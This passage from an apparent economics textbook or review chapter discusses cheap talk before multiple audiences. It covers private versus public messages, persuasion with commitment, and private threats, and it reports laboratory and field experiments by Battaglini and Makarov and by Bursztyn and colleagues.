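The two regions can do the mediator's job themselves. The second region makes up a password and gives it to the first. It also gives the civil servant a password, which is the same one nine times out of ten, but he cannot tell whether it is. If the risk is below 5/6, he sends the first region his password, and otherwise he sends a random one. The first region spends 2/3 if it recognises the password and 1 if it doesn't. The second region learns nothing about the risk from this, and the two then swap roles. Goltsman and Pavlov show that this kind of conversation can replace the best mediator whenever both biases are in the same direction and below 1/2. With one receiver, a conversation can do so only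 if her bias is below 1/8.

If the biases have opposite signs, the best arrangement is usually unknown. With biases of 1/40 and −11/40, Goltsman and Pavlov find a combined equilibrium that gives the sender a payoff of −0.146. The best mediator gives him −0.151 if she treats the receivers separately and −0.149 if she makes her recommendations in public. The best arrangement in this case must therefore use both public and private messages.

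### Persuading only part of an audience

In the models so far, the sender cares about what every receiver does. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) studies a sender who needs to persuade only some of the receivers and can speak to each receiver privately. He can then gain credibility by being honest with the receivers he does not need to persuade.

Suppose a politician is either good or bad for the voters, and only he knows which. Each of 101 voters thinks there is a 40% chance that he is good, and votes for him if she thinks it is at least 50%. The politician uses targeted advertisements that only the recipient sees:

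- If he is good, he tells every voter so.
- If he is bad, he picks 51 voters at random and tells them that he is good. He tells the other 50 the truth.

A voter who hears "good" knows it may be a lie, but a good politician always tells her this, while a bad one does so only about 50% of the time. She now puts the probability that he is good at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 51/101), or about 57%, and votes for him. He wins whether he is good or bad, so he has no reason to change his strategy.

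Public messages could not do this, because they would persuade either everyone or no one. The sender would always choose whichever message won the election, so the voters would learn nothing from it and reject him.

If he needs a share γ of the votes and voters support him when they think the chance that he is good is at least η, the strategy works when

p/(1 − p) ≥ γη/(1 − η),

where p is the voters' prior. With η at 1/2, a large electorate and majority rule, the prior must be above 1/3. If he needs two-thirds of the votes, it must be at least 0.4.

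The result qualifies an earlier conclusion about a job applicant who always claims to be reliable. Addressing more employers does not help him if he wants to persuade them all, but it helps if he needs only one offer. Suppose ten employers each put the chance that he is reliable at 20%. If he is reliable, he tells all ten. If he is not, he makes the same claim to only one, chosen at random. An employer who hears the claim puts the chance at 71%.

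Salcedo assumes that each receiver cares only about the state and her own action, and the election example depends on this assumption. Everyone votes for the politician if he is good, so no single vote decides the result, but if he is bad he gets exactly 51 votes, and each of them is decisive. A voter who cared about who won would realise that her vote mattered only if the message was a lie, and would vote against him. The model therefore fits employers and customers better than it fits voters who want to influence the result.

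Having more receivers than the sender cares about can also make communication possible when everyone is very biased. Salcedo shows this in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model in which all the receivers have the same bias and the sender cares only about the highest few actions. If the audience is large enough, the sender can tell most receivers almost exactly what the state is and mislead only the few whose actions matter to him. If he cared about every receiver's action, he could convey nothing once the bias reached 1/4.

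### Committing to a rule in advance

A sender can sometimes commit to a rule for revealing information before he knows the state. For example, a drug company might register a trial whose results it will have to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the standard model. Receivers still draw the correct inference from each message, but the truth-telling conditions no longer apply, because the sender cannot depart from the rule once he learns the state.

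The main advantage of public talk is that a second audience can keep the sender honest, but a sender who can commit doesn't need that check. He can also send everyone the same message privately, so if receivers do not care about one another's actions, private messages are at least as good for him as public ones.

Private messages can be strictly better for the sender than public ones. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working. One hospital orders it if it thinks the chance is at least 1/2, and another if it thinks the chance is at least 3/4. The company wants as many orders as possible. If the drug works, the company tells both hospitals so. If the drug doesn't work, the company still claims that it does with probability 3/7 to the first hospital and 1/7 to the second. Each hospital is then just willing to order when told the drug works, and the company expects 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 order. With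 public reports it can expect at most 0.8, because a positive report sent as often as the first hospital would accept wouldn't convince the second.

If both hospitals required a chance of 1/2, one public report would do as well as two private ones. Arieli and Babichenko (2019) connect the question of when public messages are best with the core of a cooperative game, which is the set of ways to divide a joint gain so that no group could do better alone.

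Salcedo considers commitment too. The next table shows the politician's approximate chance of winning in a large electorate under majority rule.

| | Voters' prior 0.4 | Voters' prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public messages, no commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Private messages, no commitment | 1 | 0 |
| Public messages with commitment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Private messages with commitment | 1 | 0.6 |

With a prior of 0.2 and private messages, a politician who can commit always tells everyone when he is good. When he is bad, he admits it to everyone half the time, and otherwise tells a random half of the voters that he is good. Without commitment, he would never admit he is bad, because he would lose the election.

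Private messages are less useful if people pass them on. In *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang 2024), a sender commits to a rule and then either broadcasts to everyone or sends a message to a few people in a social network. Believers would already do what he wants, while sceptics need persuading. People forward a message only if it persuades them. The sender wants his information to reach the sceptics but not the believers, since bad news could dissuade the believers.

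Zhang finds that if a sender wants to persuade as many people as possible on average, a broadcast works at least as well, unless the sceptics have sufficiently more connections than the believers. In the basic model, both groups are equally likely to hear the message, so the sender cannot target either one. If people mostly know others who share their views, the believers hear it more often, the opposite of what the sender wants.

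A sender who dislikes risk may still prefer the network. After a broadcast, a receiver who hears no good news knows there was none, but in a network she may have missed it, so silence weakens her belief less. The sender can then announce good news more often without losing the believers when he has none to announce, although fewer people hear each announcement.

### Private threats

A leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak at home, so making one helps to show that he is serious. But Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader receiving the threat has a domestic audience too, and a public threat makes it more embarrassing for her to give in. This is a reason to deliver threats in private, as diplomats often do.

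Suppose she loses 4 by giving in, plus another 3 at home if the threat was public. If she refuses and the other side attacks, she loses 10. She therefore gives in to a private threat if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.4, and to a public one if she thinks it is above 0.7. If she puts the chance at 0.5 after a private threat and at 0.9 after a public one, both threats work, and she loses less with the private one. If she lost 7 at home instead of 3 by giving in to a public threat, only the private threat would work.

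Kurizaki concludes that a private threat can be as effective as a fully credible public one, even though the other side believes it less. But if the private threat persuaded the opposing leader only that the chance of an attack was 0.3, the leader making it would have to go public.

### Talking in front of a critical observer

Sometimes no private channel is safe, because a court may demand emails or a colleague may leak them. In *Subversive Conversations*, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2021) study what two people with the same interests can still achieve when an outsider with different interests can read everything they say.

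In their example, two managers are considering a mine. The first knows its economic benefit and the second knows its environmental cost, and each is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1. The managers want to go ahead if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. The public objects unless there is at least an even chance that the benefit is strictly larger.

If the first manager simply stated the benefit and the second then decided, they would be in trouble whenever the benefit was 0. They would approve the mine only if the cost was 0 too, and the public would know that the two were equal. A longer conversation avoids this:

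1. If the benefit is 1/2, the first manager says so. The second rejects the mine if the cost is 1 and otherwise approves it.
2. If the benefit is 0 or 1, the first manager asks what the second thinks. The second approves the mine if the cost is 0, and otherwise says only that the cost is not low.
3. The first manager then approves the mine if the benefit is 1 and rejects it if the benefit is 0.

The managers make the decision they want in all nine possible cases. Yet whenever they approve the mine, the public has no grounds to object, because it thinks the benefit is equally likely to exceed the cost or to equal it. For example, if the second manager approves at step 2, the cost is 0 but the benefit could be 0 or 1. Only the first manager knows which, and she has no reason to reveal it.

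Antic and colleagues show that such conversations exist for a wide range of preferences and prior beliefs. The observer understands every message, so the managers are not relying on a code. They need enough clearly good projects to hide the doubtful ones among, and enough different ways to group the projects. Giving observers access to an organisation's records may therefore do little to change its decisions.

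The model assumes that the observer cannot set the rules of the conversation. If the managers had to state both figures before deciding, the public could identify and oppose every mine whose benefit only equalled its cost. A rule requiring people to record certain information can therefore achieve more than a right to read whatever they choose to write.

### What the choice of channel reveals

Farrell and Gibbons left open what a receiver should conclude when a sender tells her privately what he could have said in public. If the sender chooses the channel after learning the state, his choice may reveal information. They did not pursue this because, with only two states, a choice that revealed the state would leave the sender with no further information to convey.

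McLean takes up the question using an example with three states, in which a firm may be very strong, fairly strong or weak. The firm wants to inform the credit market and discourage a potential competitor. Each listener prepares for one of the three states, and the firm gets nothing from a listener who prepares for the wrong one. If the listeners learn nothing, both prepare for a fairly strong firm. McLean gives only the signs of the firm's gains from honesty, and the numbers here are consistent with those signs.

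| | Very strong | Fairly strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the competitor | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Gain with the credit market | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Payoff if it always speaks privately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff if it always speaks publicly | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff if it speaks publicly only when very strong | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The firm can tell the credit market everything in private without telling the competitor anything, but in public it can say only whether it is very strong. It does best by asking to speak in public when it is very strong and in private otherwise.

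Everyone sees which channel the firm asks for. If it asks to speak in public, both listeners infer that it is very strong and learn nothing more from what it then says. If it asks to speak in private, they infer that it is not very strong, and the firm gives the credit market the details.

The listeners can trust the request because a false one would leave the firm worse off. A fairly strong firm would like the competitor to think it very strong, which would save it 2. But asking to speak in public would also mislead the credit market, and the firm would lose 4 as a result. A weak firm that asked would lose 3 with the credit market and gain nothing with the competitor. The request works like the civil servant's public statement, because the firm cannot mislead one listener without misleading the other.

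The opposite convention, in which a request for privacy means "very strong", is also an equilibrium. McLean rejects it by extending neologism-proofness to the choice of channel. A weak firm could ask for a private meeting and then tell the credit market that it did so only to exclude the competitor. The credit market should believe this, because the firm has no reason to lie to it in private. This explanation upsets the second equilibrium, but no such explanation upsets the first.

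Choosing the channel after learning the state does not always help the sender. If private talk can convey something to each receiver, always speaking privately is at least as good for the sender as any rule that varies with the state. McLean also finds no gain when there are two states. With three states there is a gain in some cases, but she does not identify all of them.

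## How people behave in experiments

Public talk works as the theory says only if the sender adds up his gains from all the receivers and each receiver works out the same total. Battaglini and Makarov tested 48 Princeton students to see whether people do this, in what they believed was the first laboratory experiment on public messages to several receivers. The figures here come from their 2010 working paper.

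### Joining two private games

In each round, only the sender saw the result of a coin toss. He said "heads" or "tails", and each receiver chose between two actions. The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver, playing each of six games three times. They then played 20 rounds with two receivers, playing each of five games four times. A computer formed new groups and reassigned the roles in every round. The players saw the outcome of each round before moving on.

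Each public game combined two private games. The sender earned the sum of his payoffs in the two, but he had to send both receivers the same message. The table shows his points in the game of mutual discipline.

| Who believes the sender | Heads, he tells the truth | Heads, he lies | Tails, he tells the truth | Tails, he lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First receiver | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Second receiver | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
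| Both | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Whatever the coin shows, the sender wants the first receiver to believe "tails" and the second to believe "heads". When both hear the same message, he earns 30 by telling the truth and 20 by lying successfully, so he should be honest.

Senders told the truth 43% of the time in the first private game, 62.5% of the time in the second, and 94% of the time in the combined game. The predicted rate for the private games is 50%, because a message unrelated to the result of a fair coin toss is true half the time.

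The two private games differ only in their labels, so the gap between 43% and 62.5% must come from the labels or from chance. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that some students checked only the payoffs for heads, where only the first game has a conflict of interest.

### What senders did

The next table covers all five public games. The two numbers in each pair are the sender's gains from honesty for heads and for tails. A receiver counts as believing the message if she took the action that would be best for her if it were true.

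| Case | Gains with first receiver | Gains with second receiver | Truth told (predicted) | First receiver believed | Second receiver believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (10, 10) | (25, 25) | 1.000 (1) | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| One-sided discipline | (25, 25) | (−15, −15) | 0.922 (1) | 0.969 | 0.172 |
| Mutual discipline | (−10, 20) | (20, −10) | 0.938 (1) | 0.953 | 0.922 |
| Subversion | (10, 10) | (−15, −15) | 0.797 (0.5) | 0.219 | 0.688 |
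| No communication | (−15, −15) | (−20, −20) | 0.563 (0.5) | 0.547 | 0.703 |

Battaglini and Makarov compared each public game with the two private games it combines. In all ten comparisons, the results matched the theory's predictions about whether and how the senders' honesty would change. In six of them the theory predicted no change, but with about 70 choices per game, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

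The other four comparisons are a stronger test. Honesty rose in both comparisons for mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, senders told the truth 72% of the time when speaking privately to a receiver they wanted to mislead, and 92% of the time when a friendly receiver was listening too. Under subversion, honesty towards the friendly receiver fell from 97% to 80%. Every student played the private games first, but practice alone would not raise honesty in some games and lower it in another.

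Under subversion, 80% of messages were still true, far above the predicted 50%, even though honesty lowered senders' earnings. If receivers responded the same way to true and false messages, a true message earned the sender about 7 points on average and a false one about 18.

### What receivers did

Receivers' trust matched the theory in eight of the ten comparisons, but in only two of the four where the theory predicts a change.

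One of the two failures is minor. The second receiver in the mutual discipline game should have become more trusting when the message was public, but her rate of belief rose only from 85% to 92%, which was not statistically significant. The rate had little room to rise because receivers in the private game already believed the message much more often than the 50% that Battaglini and Makarov take as the prediction.

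Following the sender's message need not be a mistake, although it has been called credulity. If the sender says "heads" every time, a receiver who always follows him is right half the time, and she could do no better by ignoring him. In the private game, senders were honest 62.5% of the time, so following them was the better choice.

The failure in one-sided discipline is more serious. Second receivers could trust the sender there, and 92% of messages were true, but they believed only 17% of them. They would have earned about 14 points a round by following every message and 7.5 by choosing at random. Instead, they mostly did the opposite of what the message implied and earned about 3.

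Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers focused on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other audience. This explains why they were suspicious, but not how strongly. In the private version of the same conflict, receivers believed 56% of messages, and a receiver who had forgotten the other audience should have believed about the same share.

Subversion fits the explanation even less well. The first receiver's interests there match the sender's, and she believed 97% of messages in private but only 22% in public, so she evidently noticed the other audience and overreacted to it. The second receiver, whom the sender wanted to mislead, believed 69%. The 22% and 69% would fit the explanation if they were swapped, but the working paper's other calculations use them in this order.

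In one-sided discipline, the second receiver's suspicion gave the sender more reason to be honest, because a receiver who does the opposite of what the sender says does what the sender wants when the sender tells the truth. The friendly first receiver therefore still learned the state, and only the suspicious second receiver lost out.

### What changed with practice

In one-sided and mutual discipline, the second receiver's conflict with the sender disappears when she considers the whole audience. Battaglini and Makarov's estimates imply that her error rate across these two games fell from about 61% in the first public round to 27% in the twentieth. Nearly all the errors came from one-sided discipline, so she was probably still wrong about half the time in that game by the twentieth round. Battaglini and Makarov's conclusion that mistakes tend to disappear is too optimistic for that game.

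Their method cannot show whether the senders' excess honesty faded too, because it measures the distance between a choice and the predicted probability. If the prediction is 50%, every choice is the same distance from it, so the measure never changes. For the same reason, their finding that players make more mistakes when interests conflict follows from how they define a mistake.

In the published version (2014), Battaglini and Makarov add that some people are systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers. The working paper classes 38% of senders as truthful in public whether or not the game gave them a reason to lie. However, a typical student had such a reason in fewer than three public rounds as sender, so some would have looked consistently honest by luck.

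### A weaker effect in a second experiment

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) also found that public talk disciplines senders, but much less than the theory predicts. It interprets the results with the level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another. The same people reasoned fewer steps ahead when communication was public.

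Under one-sided discipline, an extra step of reasoning can change how the second receiver responds. If she thinks only that the sender wants to mislead her, she will do the opposite of what he says. She will trust him only if she also thinks that he would lose more from the same lie with the other receiver than he would gain by misleading her.

Having two receivers does not seem to make the reasoning harder. Drugov and colleagues were surprised to find that people reasoned further when they communicated privately with two receivers than with one. Battaglini and Makarov could not test this, because they compared one receiver in private with two in public.

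It is not clear why the two experiments found effects of such different sizes. Both observed the same people in private and in public, so that design choice doesn't explain the difference. Battaglini and Makarov's students had 18 rounds of practice before they spoke in public, and honesty in the mutual discipline game then earned them 50% more than a successful lie. In theory, only the sign of the sender's total gain matters, but people may respond more reliably when the gain is large and they are familiar with the game.

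The disciplining effect is the difference between the rates of honesty in public and in private, so it can be small because people are already honest in private. In one of Battaglini and Makarov's two comparisons for mutual discipline, public honesty was close to 100%, but this was only 31 percentage points higher than private honesty, instead of the predicted 50.

### How far to rely on honesty

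Many experiments on cheap talk, including the one by Li and Peeters with competing entrants, find more honesty than the theory predicts. But in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found that senders sometimes deceived a receiver even when the two had no conflict of interest. They also found more miscommunication than in earlier experiments, though some participants still seemed to dislike lying.

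Cabrales and colleagues used some games in which interests conflicted and some in which they did not. Battaglini and Makarov also mixed the two kinds, yet their senders told the truth 96.5% of the time in private when interests agreed. Mixing the games is therefore not enough to make people deceive a receiver who shares their interests.

Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish explanations of excess honesty based on people's preferences, such as a taste for telling the truth or concern for the other player, from those based on limits on strategic thinking. The distinction matters for prediction because a sender who dislikes lying will probably stay honest, while one who has not yet noticed that lying would benefit them may soon learn.

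### Career ambitions that classmates could see

Outside the laboratory, researchers have added a second audience to decisions that already mattered to people. In *'Acting Wife'*, Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais (2017) studied a questionnaire that 355 students filled in on the first day of an elite American MBA programme. The students answered questions about the jobs they wanted, and the career office said it would use the answers to find them summer internships.

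The career adviser would see every student's answers. Half the forms said that the class would discuss "your" answers, and the other half said "anonymized" answers, so the wording determined whether a student expected classmates to see what she had written. A single woman might want to seem ambitious to the adviser but worry that this would put off potential partners in the class.

The table gives the average answers of the 60 single women.

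| | Adviser only | Adviser and classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Desired pay | $131,000 | $113,000 |
| Days of travel a month | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Hours of work a week | 52.2 | 48.3 |
| Professional ambition (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Tendency to lead (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Writing skills (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Single women scored 0.56 standard deviations lower on an index of six career answers, which excluded writing skills, when they expected classmates to see the form. The researchers simulated 10,000 random reassignments of the two versions of the form, and only two produced an effect as large. The index did not change significantly for men or for women in relationships, although women in relationships also offered to work about four fewer hours a week.

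With the second audience, an adviser could also no longer identify the most ambitious single women from their answers. When only the adviser would see the answers, 42% of single women gave themselves the top rating for ambition and 32% said they would travel as much as necessary. When classmates would see them too, none gave either answer. This loss of information resembles subversion. In a model by Bursztyn and colleagues, ambitious single women similarly turn down a prestigious internship if others will see their choice, so they look the same as less ambitious ones. The career office decided not to use the questionnaires after it saw the size of the effect.

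Three months later, Bursztyn and colleagues kept the adviser as one audience and changed the other. Forty of the single women chose between pairs of hypothetical jobs, knowing they might discuss their answers in a small group. Some were in all-female groups, and the rest were each the only woman in a group of men.

- Among women grouped with women, 68% preferred a higher salary with longer hours. Among those grouped with men, 43% did, a difference that was only marginally significant.
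- Among women grouped with women, 79% preferred fast promotion with constant travel to slower promotion with none. Among those grouped with men, 37% did.
- The groups did not differ on a choice between a job with social impact and one with friendly colleagues.

These results make general modesty an unlikely explanation. Single women did not play down their writing skills, and their answers about pay and promotion depended on who was in the group. Single women and women in relationships also gave similar answers when only the adviser would see them.

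Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that another difference between the two groups could still be responsible. Some women may be shy specifically about revealing ambition, and that shyness may also make them more likely to be single. A further comparison, which the researchers had not planned, gave mixed support for the dating explanation. Among the 21 women grouped with men, those with more unmarried men in their group were less likely to choose the higher salary, but no less likely to choose fast promotion.

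Non-experimental data on course grades show a similar pattern. Across seven years of students, unmarried women scored 71 for class participation, which classmates see, and married women scored 78. On exams and problem sets, which classmates do not see, unmarried women scored 79 and married women 80. Men's participation grades hardly varied with marital status.

### Sign-ups for test preparation

Bursztyn and Jensen (2015), in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, offered eleventh-grade students at four low-income high schools in Los Angeles a free online course to prepare for the SAT, a university entrance test. On sign-up forms that differed by one word, they promised to keep the student's decision private from everyone, either "including" or "except" the other students in the room.

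In ordinary classes, sign-up was 11 percentage points lower when classmates would know, while in honours classes it was no different. Students in the two kinds of class may differ in many ways, so a better comparison is among students who took some classes of each kind. Their timetable determined which class they were in when the researchers visited.

| Where the student received the offer | Effect on sign-up of letting classmates know |
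|---|---|
| Ordinary class | −15 percentage points |
| Honours class | +8 percentage points |

The same kind of student therefore hid an interest in the course from one audience and showed it to another. In Bursztyn and Jensen's working paper, the effects were 25 points in each direction, so the directions are more certain than the sizes.

Signing up for the course differs from the firm's statement about its profits because the course is useful to a student even if nobody learns that she took it. The experiment therefore shows how one audience can discourage or encourage a worthwhile action, rather than how two audiences interpret the same signal.

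Bursztyn and Jensen see the results as broadly consistent with Austen-Smith and Fryer's account of students who give up education to stay in a group. Most of the students were Hispanic, and there were too few others to test whether the effect is specific to minorities. A simpler explanation is that students copy what is normal in the room. In ordinary classes, publicity put off only those who said popularity was important to them. This fits a concern about peers' reactions, but it does not show that the peers were drawing conclusions about anyone's loyalty.

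Bursztyn and Jensen also studied an online learning system that began displaying the names of its top scorers. Among more than 5,000 students, mostly in remedial courses, performance fell by 24%. It fell by 40% among those who had been doing best, while the weakest students improved slightly. Strong performers often slip back towards the average, which could explain part of this pattern but not the overall fall. The change reached every school at once and introduced points as well as public rankings, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of an audience than the sign-up forms are.

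Both sets of field experiments show that senders change a signal when they expect someone else to see it, as Battaglini and Makarov's senders did. Neither set measured what the career adviser or the classmates inferred, although the laboratory results depart most from the theory in receivers' inferences.

### Adjusting the truth-telling test

An analyst can allow for some honesty by adding a cost of lying, k, to the test. Public talk is then credible if the sender's total gain from honesty is at least −k in each state. For example, if a potential competitor joins the firm's audience and the firm's total gains fall to (−1, 3), a cost of lying of 1 would restore the firm's credibility.

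Some senders may also be more honest than others. Suppose 30% of firms always tell the truth, the rest always say "high", and high and low profits are equally likely. A listener who hears "high" should then think high profits have a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.35), or about 59%. That is enough for raters who upgrade the firm at anything above 50%, but not for someone who needs to be 75% sure. A claim that fails the standard test can therefore still influence a listener who is close to changing her mind.

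To model inattention, suppose the raters always consider both audiences, but the union does so only with probability a and otherwise acts as if the firm had said nothing. The firm's gains with the union then shrink from (−2, 5) to (−2a, 5a). Adding its gains of (5, −2) with the raters gives (5 − 2a, 5a − 2), so the statement is credible only if a is at least 0.4. If the raters and the union were equally inattentive, both sets of gains would shrink by the same factor and the firm would still tell the truth, although fewer listeners would act on it.

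An inattentive rival can make a public statement more credible. In the example of subversion, the firm gains 4 in either state by being honest with its supplier, but by being honest with its rival it loses 6 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the rival ignores the announcement at least a third of the time, the firm's expected gain from honesty is no longer negative in either state, so the supplier can believe the announcement.

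How much inattention to assume depends on the audience's experience. Bond-raters who read a firm's statements every quarter have many chances to learn what else the firm stands to gain or lose. Voters who hear a candidate once are more like the first-round receivers in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, who had no earlier rounds to learn from.
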